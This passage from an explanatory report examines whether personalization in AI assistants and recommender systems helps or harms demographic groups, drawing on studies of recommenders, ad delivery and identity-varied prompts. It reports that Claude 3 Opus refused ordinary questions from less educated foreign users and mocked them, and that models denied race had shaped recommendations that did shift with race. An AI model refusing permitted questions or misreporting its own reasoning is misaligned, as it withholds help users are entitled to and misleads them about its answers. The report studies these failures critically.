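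Telling people what they stand to gain requires measuring it, which is hard when there are many groups. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues study when a test can show that every group gains at least one percentage point of accuracy. Each yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups, so 19 traits define 524,288 of them. Even a dataset of all 8 billion people on Earth would have only about 15,000 people per group. With so many groups, many will appear to lose by chance, which makes it hard to pick out one group with a real loss. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that no test can guarantee a reliable answer in this case. With 50,000 records, the limit is three traits. As a rule of thumb, each group should contain more people than there are groups.

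These are worst-case limits, and a developer who knows more about the data can do better. The results can also depend on how performance is measured. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, extend the approach to any measure of performance, including the error in a numerical prediction. They added age and race to a model of how long intensive-care patients stay in hospital. When the model predicted only whether a stay would exceed three days, accuracy appeared to fall by 2.2 points for non-white patients aged 18 to 45, but there were too few data to test reliably whether personalization helped every group. When it predicted the length of the stay, every group's error fell, and they did not find the data insufficient for testing.

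### What changes in open-ended chat

An assistant has no single error rate, and it usually infers traits instead of asking for them. A developer can easily get a baseline by running the same assistant with its memory off. The developer then has to replace the error rate with a measure that suits the request, such as accuracy for questions with right answers.

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) came close to testing the first condition. They gave 15 language models a standard test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how Kevin most likely feels when he is unexpectedly promoted. The questions are about other people, so facts about the user shouldn't matter, and the researchers removed those whose answers might reasonably vary with background. In both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, adding a user profile lowered accuracy, and it did so more when the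 user faced economic or social barriers than when the user was wealthy and well-connected. Claude's accuracy fell from 90.9% without a profile to 80.1% with the wealthy user's profile and 77.4% with the disadvantaged user's. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 84.9% to 81.6% and 76.6%, respectively.

The second condition also fails, because the disadvantaged users would have got better answers with the other profile. When everyone asks the same questions and the right answers don't depend on the user, the second condition is equivalent to equal accuracy for all groups. If one group had lower accuracy, its members would get more accurate answers by passing as members of the other.

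Only 33 questions were left in the test, so each is worth three percentage points, and these models are now old. Not every model got worse, as GPT-OSS 20B improved from 63.6% to about 70% with either kind of profile. The cause also seems to differ from the one in the four-group example, since a large language model is not too simple to combine age and sex. When Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning behind wrong answers, they found that most models had given the profile too much weight. Training a small model to disregard irrelevant profiles reduced the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users from 5.5 points to 2.3 points in the opposite direction, but also made the model worse at following instructions.

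Many requests have no right answer, so for these the developer needs to know what users want. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) measures how closely a model's tolerance for toxic language matches each user's. Most personalization methods improved the match for most racial groups, but one made it worse for users of mixed race. This result is only suggestive, because the groups differed in size and the toxicity scores were automatic, but it matches the pattern in the apnoea table.

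Personalization may benefit every group without making the assistant's picture of individual users more accurate. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to users' values on average, but did so by pulling answers towards what is typical of each group. Such an assistant could satisfy both conditions and still serve a user with unusual views worse than before.

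The idea of truthful reporting needs the most rethinking. Weeber and colleagues point out that assistants in real use often have access to names and past chats, but less often to explicit statements of a trait. Without a form to leave blank, the closest users can come to withholding a trait is to delete memories, give a different name or write in a more standard dialect. A developer could check whether any group would get better answers by doing these things. Turning memory off doesn't fully opt a user out, because the assistant may still guess a trait from the wording of a question, and Joren and colleagues' scheme fails when a system guesses.

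### Is a fair general-purpose model impossible?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model can't meet the standard technical criteria for fairness, however good the measurements become. Researchers already knew that several of these criteria conflict, but Anthis and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model can't meet even one nontrivial criterion. Some of their premises depend on one model serving many uses, and others would apply to a chatbot that only gave salary advice.

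The argument about group criteria depends on the assistant having many uses. Demographic parity, for example, requires a model to make positive decisions at the same rate for every group. A bank can calculate these rates for loan applicants in one city, but an assistant that screens CVs, drafts emails and answers medical questions around the world has no obvious population to calculate them for. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair across all the populations someone might apply it to.

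They similarly argue that removing information about every trait that is sensitive in some context would leave a model of little use in any context. A bank may want a model with no information about gender, for example, but that model couldn't help someone write an email about sexism at work or give sound advice to someone who is pregnant.

The best reply is that a model can use a person's sex in one request and disregard it in another. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tests a method that rewrites each question to remove identity details that don't affect what a good answer should contain. Its rewritten questions agreed with human judgments 98.8% of the time, although it sometimes deleted a detail that mattered. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to be fair in context, but warn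 that a model enforcing fairness could repeat its own blind spots. Lechner and colleagues' proof concerns fairness across every conceivable population, but a company needs fairness only across the populations that use its product.

Other premises depend little on how many uses a model has. "Fairness through unawareness" requires that a model not receive sensitive traits, but ordinary text contains cues to those traits, so even the salary chatbot can't meet the requirement. This objection is correct, but unawareness was never a good target for an assistant that may need to know a patient's sex. Anthis and colleagues also note that combining two fair systems can produce an unfair one. An assistant that retrieves memories and then writes an answer combines systems in this way, so a developer should test the whole assistant as well as its parts.

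Counterfactual fairness, a further criterion, requires that a person would have received the same answer had they belonged to another group. Getting the same answer after changing only the name doesn't establish this, because someone who had grown up in another group would differ in much more than their name. This problem exists even for a single task, and it grows with every new context because each involves different causal relationships.

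The paper's title overstates its conclusion. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, that new criteria might avoid the problems, and that nobody has worked out how far models can satisfy the existing ones. Fair use could plausibly avoid some of these problems. It compares a group's results with and without personal information, so it doesn't need one standard of equality for every task. But a developer has to check it separately for each important use, because a group could gain on recipes, lose on medical questions and show no loss on average.

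*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) recommends stating the amount, the concept, the kind of output and the population before measuring anything. For Emma and Jack, this might be the average difference between the salaries an assistant recommends to equally qualified women and men, in answers to software engineers in the United States. A developer can measure this difference even if they can't determine whether the assistant is fair in general.

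Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, accept that nobody can specify fair outcomes in advance for every use, and propose duties to gather information instead. Companies that supply models would study how their training decisions affect fairness and disclose who uses the models. Companies that build products with them would disclose how personalization works and which social groups their users belong to, and would test the products before and after release. The proposal's weak point is that companies need data on social groups to tell which group is worse off, but some users, such as non-citizens and queer people, may have good reason not to identify themselves. Raman and colleagues suggest collecting as few traits as possible, keeping them separate from other data and giving only auditors and public agencies access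 to the demographic data.

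## What recommender systems show about tailoring and group gaps

Film sites, music services and online shops adapted to individual users long before AI assistants did. Their recommender systems also record whether a person watches a suggested film or ignores it, so researchers can compare a prediction with what the person later did.

### Why some people's tastes are easier to predict

Most of these systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of other people. The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and almost every cell is empty because nobody tries more than a small fraction of the items. A common method gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then adjusts them until multiplying a user's numbers by an item's and adding the results reproduces the recorded clicks and ratings. If a user's numbers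 are 2 and 0.5 and a film's are 1.5 and 1, the predicted score is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. The system can then score films that the user has never seen.

Training reduces the total error over all recorded clicks and ratings, so people who click a lot and people with common tastes influence the model most. If someone likes three famous thrillers, the system can base its suggestions on the histories of thousands of others who like them, but it has very little data for someone whose three favorite obscure Hungarian folk albums may be shared by only a dozen people.

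This can disadvantage a demographic group even if the system has no record of who belongs to it. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017) gives the example of a course recommender that underestimates how much women would like science and engineering because few women study those subjects.

In *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested whether recommendation accuracy differed by age and gender in two sets of logged data. In such tests, researchers hide part of each user's history, have the system make a list of recommendations from the rest, and check how many of the hidden items appear and how near the top. Accuracy differed between demographic groups in both datasets, and the differences sometimes, but not always, matched the sizes of the groups.

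*Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2022) repeated the work with a different algorithm, using data from about 359,000 users of the music service Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. Predictions were more accurate for men than for women in both datasets, although in the music data the gap was significant on only one of three accuracy measures. Accuracy also fell steadily with age once the researchers divided listeners into age bands of equal size. Recommendations were better for people from countries with many users, but not for people from richer countries.

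The best predictor of recommendation accuracy was how much people used the service, followed by how popular their tastes were. Both vary between groups. The lowest of seven usage bands included 24% of listeners aged 34 and over, compared with 11% of those aged 18 and under. Heavy use may make up for unusual tastes. *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (2025) describes earlier evidence that children's preferences differ from those of mainstream users, yet in the music data the youngest listeners received comparatively accurate recommendations.

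Older listeners may get worse recommendations because they listen less, or they may listen less because the recommendations are worse. Logged data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they leave out people who gave up on the service. Neophytou and colleagues mention a similar problem with search engines, where dissatisfied people keep using the engine only for very easy searches, so the results measured for them look good.

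### What narrowing a gap costs

In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared the most active 5% of users with everyone else, using Amazon data on beauty products, groceries and health products. All four systems they tested were far more accurate for the active users. They then added a step that picks each user's ten recommendations again from a longer list, maximizing total predicted preference while keeping the gap in average accuracy between the two groups under a set limit.

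With one system on the grocery data, average accuracy rose with the constraint, from 38.9 to 40.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy fell from 68.3 to 50.0 for active users and rose from 36.1 to 39.2 for the rest. Each active user lost about six times as much as each other user gained, but the averages imply that the others outnumbered active users by about 11 to 1 in the test.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the constraint lowered the average because the group it protected was small. Here the disadvantaged users are the large majority, so the result doesn't show that a developer can protect a small demographic group without lowering the average.

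The active users' loss was also unnecessary. Recommendations aren't scarce, so the shop could give the less active users their improved lists and let the active users keep their old ones. On these figures, the average would be about 41.6, higher than with the constraint. Only the limit on the gap rules this out, so the active users' loss is a clear case of levelling down.

The improvement for less active users also needs scrutiny. Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* that the original method assumed access to relevance labels, which record the items that really suited each user. A live system has to estimate these. They repeated the experiment without the labels on eight datasets, with six recommendation algorithms and two ways of grouping users. On average, the gap shrank by 41.7% and overall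 accuracy rose by 4.4%, so the main result held. The gap shrank least on the two Amazon datasets, which come from the kind of shop Li and colleagues had studied.

The averages hide cases where the trade-off was poor. The table compares the grocery result with another from Li and colleagues, where shoppers were grouped by their most expensive purchase, and with a music result from Rahmani and colleagues. The two papers tested accuracy differently, so only changes within a row are meaningful.

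| Favoured group | Favoured users | Other users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active 5% of grocery shoppers | 68.3 → 50.0 | 36.1 → 39.2 | 38.9 → 40.1 |
| 5% of grocery shoppers with the dearest purchase | 51.5 → 38.8 | 38.1 → 39.0 | 38.9 → 39.0 |
| 20% of music listeners with the most popular artists in their history | 8.1 → 5.4 | 5.0 → 5.3 | 5.6 → 5.4 |

In the second row, the favoured shoppers lose 12.7 points and the others gain 0.9. In the third, the gap almost disappears and the average falls.

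### Keeping a person's lesser interests

Calibration doesn't require the developer to define any groups. *Calibrated recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, and who could reasonably expect suggestions in about the same proportions. A system trained for accuracy may suggest only romances, because if each film this person watches has a 70% chance of being a romance, a romance is the more likely match for every place on the list.

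The remedy is to choose the list again, one film at a time, with a score that also rewards the right mix. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, write it as

score = (1 − λ) × relevance + λ × calibration,

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the mix matters. Suppose λ is 0.5, the list already has two romances, and calibration is 1 minus the distance between the list's share of romance and the target of 0.7. The next romance has a relevance of 0.90 and the best action film 0.70.

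- Adding the romance makes the list 100% romance, which is 0.30 from the target. Its score is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80.
- Adding the action film makes the list 67% romance, which is about 0.03 from the target. Its score is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.835.

The action film gets the third place, although with λ at 0 the romance would have won.

Calibration does not use the viewer's sex. If most women on the site watch mainly romance, a woman who also likes action films still gets some action recommendations, because the target comes from her own viewing history. This makes calibration attractive to anyone who wants to help people with unusual tastes without sorting users by sex or age.

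Calibration doesn't fix poor predictions for a group with little data, though, because three badly chosen action films meet the 30% target as well as three good ones. Someone who has watched only four films also has no reliable proportions to match. The history may also reflect what the site chose to show. If the site rarely offered a woman action films in the past, a calibrated list will continue to offer her few.

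### Recommendations that shape the next round of data

A site's recommendations influence the data its system later learns from. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They found that popular items became more dominant, the system recommended a narrower range of items overall, and users' experiences became more alike. Users' recorded tastes also shifted, and the effects were generally stronger for users in the minority group.

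*Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes how such a simulation works. The program trains a recommender on real ratings and makes a list of recommended items for each user. Each simulated user accepts some of the items according to a fixed probability rule. The program adds the accepted items to the user's profile with estimated ratings, retrains the recommender on the enlarged profiles, and repeats the cycle.

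The simulation uses estimated ratings instead of listeners' actual reactions. A real listener who hates a suggested song can skip it, and the system learns from the skip. Real people also hear about music from friends and search for it themselves. Without these corrections, a simulation will probably exaggerate how fast a bias grows, but it still identifies a mechanism that could operate more slowly on a real site.

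The mix of users can change too. In a simulation from *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), a platform starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The chance that a newcomer belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. In the long run the second group falls to 8.9% of users, so a group can become scarce even if it starts out slightly larger. But this rule favours neither group on average, and one simulation run doesn't show how often such a collapse would happen.

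Neophytou and colleagues describe a more directed loop, in which a group gets slightly worse recommendations, so it uses the service less and supplies less data, which makes its recommendations worse still. Each step is plausible, but researchers can't measure the whole loop from logged data. They would have to change the recommendations on a live service and follow what people did.

### Job adverts that reach one group more than another

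Online advertising provides field evidence because researchers can buy real adverts and see who receives them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advert for careers in science and technology across 190 countries. They targeted both men and women, but more men saw it.

Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, so a lack of interest does not seem to explain why fewer women were shown it. The 2019 journal version of *Algorithmic Bias?* attributes the gap to price. Many advertisers want to reach young women, especially those aged 25 to 34, according to a summary from the Lazaridis Institute, so it costs more to show them any advert. An algorithm that gets the most views for the money will therefore buy more views from men. Companies advertising other products to women had unintentionally reduced the number of women who saw the job advert.

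*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on Facebook, which held an automatic auction among eligible adverts to fill each space. The researchers ran the same advert, targeted at the same audience, changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. At the lowest budgets, more than 55% of the people who saw the advert were men, compared with less than 45% at the highest.

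The content of an advert had a much larger effect. Platforms may let an advert win with a lower bid if they predict that it will interest the user. With the same budget and no targeting by sex, an advert about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men on average, while the audience for one about cosmetics was over 90% women. The picture accounted for most of the difference. When the researchers swapped the two pictures partway through, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before.

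To find out whether Facebook was judging the pictures automatically, Ali and colleagues made them 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. These adverts still reached significantly different audiences, so viewers' reactions to the pictures can't have been the cause. Facebook was apparently predicting from the image who would be interested.

The same thing happened with job adverts. One for lumber industry work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, one for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and one for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. Facebook didn't report race, so the researchers estimated it by uploading lists from North Carolina's voter records in which Black and white voters lived in different media markets, then checking where each advert appeared. These are extreme cases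 from a small set of adverts run with Facebook set to maximize clicks, so they don't show how skewed job adverts were in general.

These advertising studies show that good intentions are not enough to prevent group gaps, since no advertiser asked for the skewed audiences. Lambrecht and Tucker's result also shows that a gap in what people receive may not reflect their preferences. An auditor who saw only that women received fewer science job adverts might have blamed a stereotype in the model, but removing it would not have changed the advertising prices that caused the gap.

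### Language models as recommenders

A language model can recommend films or jobs from a written description of the user, without a table of other people's ratings. *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023) introduced FaiRLLM, an early benchmark for this use. It covers eight sensitive attributes and checks how recommendations change when the request mentions one of them. ChatGPT's recommendations were unfair by the benchmark's measures.

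That finding is now mostly of historical interest, because ChatGPT's models have changed and the test can't show whether a difference matters. A list that changes when the user mentions being 70 may be worse, better or just different. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, separates tests of whether the output changes from tests of whether users benefit equally. It cites CFaiRLLM, a 2025 framework by Deldjoo and Noia, as a move towards measuring benefit. In this report's terms, the field has been shifting from testing for equal treatment to testing for equal quality. According to the survey, the newer tests are only as good as their estimates of what each user wants.

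Such estimates can come from real histories. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) gives four open models a user's past choices, once with three sensitive attributes and once without. The models must make recommendations without a shortlist, because a shortlist would inflate their scores. Comparing the two sets of recommendations can show whether the attributes improve accuracy for each group, which is close to the first of Suriyakumar and colleagues' conditions for fair use.

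Developers can delete an attribute from the prompt to try to stop a model from using it, but *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) notes that the user's past behaviour still contains patterns linked to that attribute.

Another option is to tell the model to be fair. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) tests such instructions when the only clue to the user's group is a pronoun or a social role. The instructions require no training and improved fairness by 74% in the best case. Fairness here is measured by how much the recommendations differ with and without the clue, so a model could score well by ignoring a detail that the user wanted it to consider.

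A more technical approach changes the numbers that represent a user inside the model. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) first finds the part of those numbers that reveals a chosen attribute, such as gender, and removes it. A small added component then controls how strongly to suppress each of several attributes, so that information useful for recommendations can stay. On two real datasets, this made sensitive attributes harder to infer, while recommendation quality stayed competitive with other methods. The method relies heavily on users' histories, however, so it offers less to new users.

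### Recommendations that follow a revealed identity

These methods are meant to remove the influence of identity, but some users mention their identity because they want it to affect the answer. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem with about 120,000 invented requests to seven models of that year. The requests asked for universities in the United States or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. In some, the user stated that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. In others, the user mentioned something that the models associate with one of those groups, or used grammar from a dialect. The rest contained no clue to the user's race. The researchers then used government statistics to find what share of people at each recommended place belonged to the user's race.

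An explicit statement had a strong effect, except for White users. An association had a smaller but consistently significant effect, and dialect made little or no difference. The dialect result is hard to reconcile with that of Tonneau and colleagues, cited by Weeber and colleagues, who found that dialect changed answers more than names or past chats did. The difference may be partly because Kantharuban and colleagues mostly varied grammar, which is only one part of written dialect.

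A student who says "keep in mind, I am Black" may well want to hear about historically Black universities. A student who only mentions volunteering for a group that serves Black neighbourhoods hasn't asked for that, and may not be Black. Yet the models shifted their recommendations towards these universities in both cases, though less in the second.

Removing every clue about the user didn't make the recommendations neutral. White users got about the same recommendations whether or not they mentioned race, which suggests that the models' default already suited them. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to be recommended places with a larger share of people of their own race. This is evidence that an assistant can treat people unfairly even when it knows nothing about them. But the share of one's own race at a university is a poor measure of whether it is a good choice, and nobody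 asked real applicants which list they preferred.

Even when users clearly invited personalization, the recommendations could be narrow. For openly Black users, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, which would have given those users an oversimplified picture of where Black people live. The neighbourhoods recommended by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro contained more than half of those residents.

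The researchers also asked the models whether race had influenced their recommendations. When users had only hinted at their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. The neighbourhoods Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended were 12.5% Black on average when it had no clue to the user's race. For Black users, the average was 17.1% when the model denied that race had played a part and 36.5% when it said race had. Some denials were nearly true, but a user can't tell which. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the figure was 11.2% both when the model denied that race had played a part and when it had no clue to race.

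### From ranked lists to conversation

The models changed the wording of their recommendations as well as the universities they recommended. When users differed only in dialect, the models put more emphasis on lenient admissions for Hispanic students and on part-time work for Black students. When a student's race was stated explicitly, they mentioned science programmes more to Asian students and agricultural programmes more to Black students. Two students could receive the same five universities but form different ideas of what they were capable of, and the usual accuracy scores for recommenders would rate the two lists as identical.

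With free text, researchers also lose a check that recommender research depends on. They can hide a film that someone watched and see whether a recommender suggests it, but they have no hidden item that shows what career advice Emma should have received. Calibration also suits only some tasks. An assistant that suggests dinner every week could match a person's mix of tastes over ten weeks, but it would make no sense to recommend one medical treatment 70% of the time and another 30% because the patient had asked about them in that ratio.

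The new-user problem is also different for assistants. A film site that knows nothing about a visitor usually recommends what is popular. An assistant can guess a user's background from the first message, so it can give stereotyped answers before it has any history to learn from. But it doesn't need other users with the same taste. It can discuss Hungarian folk albums because people have written about them, even if no other user has ever asked. Having few similar users should therefore matter less for obscure subjects than it does in collaborative filtering, though it can matter again when a reward model learns from pooled choices which kinds of answer people like.

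Users can also correct an assistant in words. Someone who is tired of romances can say so, whereas many recommenders adjust only after the user's clicks change. But this only helps with faults the user can see. The women who never received the science job advert couldn't see that they had missed it, so they couldn't correct the system. Users would have the same problem if an assistant chose which vacancies to mention, particularly if employers paid for a place in the answer.

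## Experiments that change only who the user appears to be

Researchers can run counterfactual tests on an assistant, changing only the cue to the user's identity. This makes cause and effect much easier to establish than in studies of recommender systems, which mostly have to rely on data about what people happened to click.

Researchers usually choose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user. For example, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ask whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. They ask this with a cue for one group, such as a memory that the user's name is Tyrone, with a cue for another group, and with no cue.

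Comparing the answers given to the two groups measures unequal treatment, while comparing either group's answers with those to the same question without cues about the user measures the effect of giving the model any information about the user. In several of the experiments below, adding information changed the answers much more than changing the group did.

### Biographies in front of exam questions

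In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. They added short biographies of users before the questions. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results don't describe current assistants.

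One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate. Another described Alexei, who grew up in a Russian village, had little schooling, writes broken English, and spends his days fishing and repairing old cars. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both.

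Another test used pairs of biographies with similar wording and the same hobbies but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
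| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's scores barely changed. Claude scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American user than for the educated one, and the same gap for the Iranian users was 25.5 points. Llama's score fell 21 points even for the educated American, so most of its drop came from putting any biography before the question. Anyone who compared only the less educated Iranian with the question without a biography would have attributed the whole drop to that user's background.

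Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when no biography was given. For the same users, GPT-4 refused 0.03% and Llama 1.83%. The accuracy scores count refusals as incorrect, so they explain part of Claude's drop in accuracy. In one case, Claude declined to say on what day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead, although it answered the question for other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users.

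Some of the mockery may have a different cause. Asked about beating inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people "in my village" don't worry about such things. It was writing as the user, which suggests that it took the biography as a character to play. The prompt made this mistake easy because it ran the biography and the question together without explaining what the biography was for. A real user would find the reply just as insulting, but a developer would need a different fix for a model that confuses its role than for one that assumes the user can't understand much.

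Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies are caricatures and may exaggerate the results. Most of these biographies also combine several cues. The less educated American, for example, has rural hobbies and writes that he "didn't get much schoolin'", which both states his education and shows his dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), which compares dialect with explicit user profiles, discusses these results as an "explicit identity penalty". But with a biography like this one, nobody can tell whether the statement or the spelling caused the penalty.

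Nobody seems to have published results from testing the same biographies on current models. Poole-Dayan and colleagues revised their paper in November 2025, but it still reports results for the same three models. The closest newer evidence comes from experiments that change how the user writes and leave out the biography.

### The effect of how people write

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, started with requests people had sent to chatbots in Chinese. They had a model translate each request into English at several skill levels, then gave a sample of 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They rated the English from 1 to 4 on its content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling.

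An extra point on one of these scales generally went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better. At the upper end of the range, moving from the bottom to the top of one scale would go with an improvement of about 0.42 points, twice the gain from the larger model. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes, but they did match poor organization and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is weak may therefore get a worse email than a fluent writer would.

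Part of this effect arises because requests with low content scores are vaguer, and vague requests tend to get worse answers regardless of the sender's nationality or fluency. The scoring was also done by another model, whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.55. Still, the result shows that an assistant can give some users worse answers without guessing anything about them.

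In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 text by native speakers of ten varieties of English, then had native speakers judge the replies. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties were rated 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension. GPT-4's replies showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5's and were friendlier, but they contained more stereotyping.

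Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used whole conversations as the cue. They took 8,011 conversations that 1,396 people had held with chatbots for the PRISM research dataset and placed each one before a fixed set of questions about health, law, government benefits, politics and pay. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or give a salary figure.

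In some of these areas, more than half of the questions got significantly different answers depending on the user's race or gender. Yet the average salary gap between groups was never much more than $400. These results are compatible because each question was tested in thousands of conversations, enough to detect very small differences, and differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions that each model was least sure about. Uncertain answers are easier to change, so the share of affected questions would probably be lower for ordinary requests.

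Some of the differences had a consistent direction. Both models recommended lower salaries to users who weren't White, and Llama recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for government benefits, even though eligibility doesn't depend on gender. On political questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent, both more often gave women and Hispanic users the answer associated with liberals, and Black users the answer associated with conservatives. Even a small shift matters on the climate question, because one group gets the correct answer less often.

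The paper's title claims more than the experiment can show, because swapping one person's conversation for another's changes much more than the user's apparent group. The conversations differed in topic as well as style, and many were about the user's values or a controversial subject. Some users may have stated their identity outright. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so an apparent effect of race may be an effect of region.

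### Salary advice

The salary experiments by Sorokovikova and colleagues used a much more direct cue, a sentence such as "I am a female". This changed salary advice far more often than personas changed scores on a knowledge test. The effect appeared in all four models, each of which had between 21 and 34 significant differences out of 100.

Sorokovikova and colleagues then combined the traits that had received the highest average figures into one profile, a "male Asian expatriate", and those that had received the lowest into another, a "female Hispanic refugee". The man got significantly higher figures in 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and seniority, which suggests that the effects of separate traits add up. The researchers chose the two profiles after seeing which traits mattered most, so the result doesn't estimate a typical gap. But an assistant could build such a profile from months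 of chats, even if the user never listed those traits together.

These gaps are much larger than the few hundred dollars that Kearney and colleagues found, probably in part because the questions differed. Sorokovikova and colleagues gave only the field, level, city and year, while Kearney and colleagues also described the job, the company, and the user's education and experience. When a question contains little information about what the work is worth, the user's profile can affect the answer more. An assistant that first asked Emma and Jack about their experience might therefore treat them more equally than one that answered straight away.

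The direction of the gap also varied across experiments. Women often got lower figures than men when they stated their sex, but Llama 3 gave women higher figures when the only cue was a past conversation. The experiments used different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the cue.

### Remembered profiles and emotional questions

Fang and colleagues' test of emotional understanding, described earlier, used profiles of 30 invented people, each in an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. Adding the profiles significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, nearly always lowering it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five models not discussed earlier.

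| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |

Llama 3.2 lost 20 points when it received the profile of an advantaged user and less than 3 more when the user was disadvantaged. Closing the gap between users would therefore leave most of the loss in place. Scores for the two profiles differed significantly in seven of the 15 models. Six of these did better for advantaged users, by about 1 to 5 points. Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users, by 6.9 points, the largest gap of any model.

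To separate the effects of particular traits, Fang and colleagues also built 81 profiles from every combination of three genders, three age bands, three religions and three ethnicities. Several models were less accurate when the user was Muslim, non-binary or over 65, but Qwen3 4B was more accurate for Muslim and non-binary users. When users asked for advice about their own feelings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave worse recommendations to women and non-binary people than to men, judged against experts' rankings of the possible reactions, while the "thinking" version of Qwen3 4B gave women and non-binary people better ones. The evidence that profiles distort these answers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that any particular group always gets worse ones.

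They tried to fix this with a form of preference tuning. They paired ordinary questions with random user profiles and generated several answers to each. Using just 500 such examples, they trained two small models to prefer correct answers that were uninfluenced by the profile and said it was irrelevant, and to avoid wrong answers.

In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, the advantage switched from privileged to disadvantaged users and became smaller. In the other, Qwen3 1.7B, the advantage for privileged users shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models also became more accurate on the emotional questions, Gemma by about 10 points and Qwen by 1, but their instruction-following scores fell by about 4 points for Gemma and 2 for Qwen.

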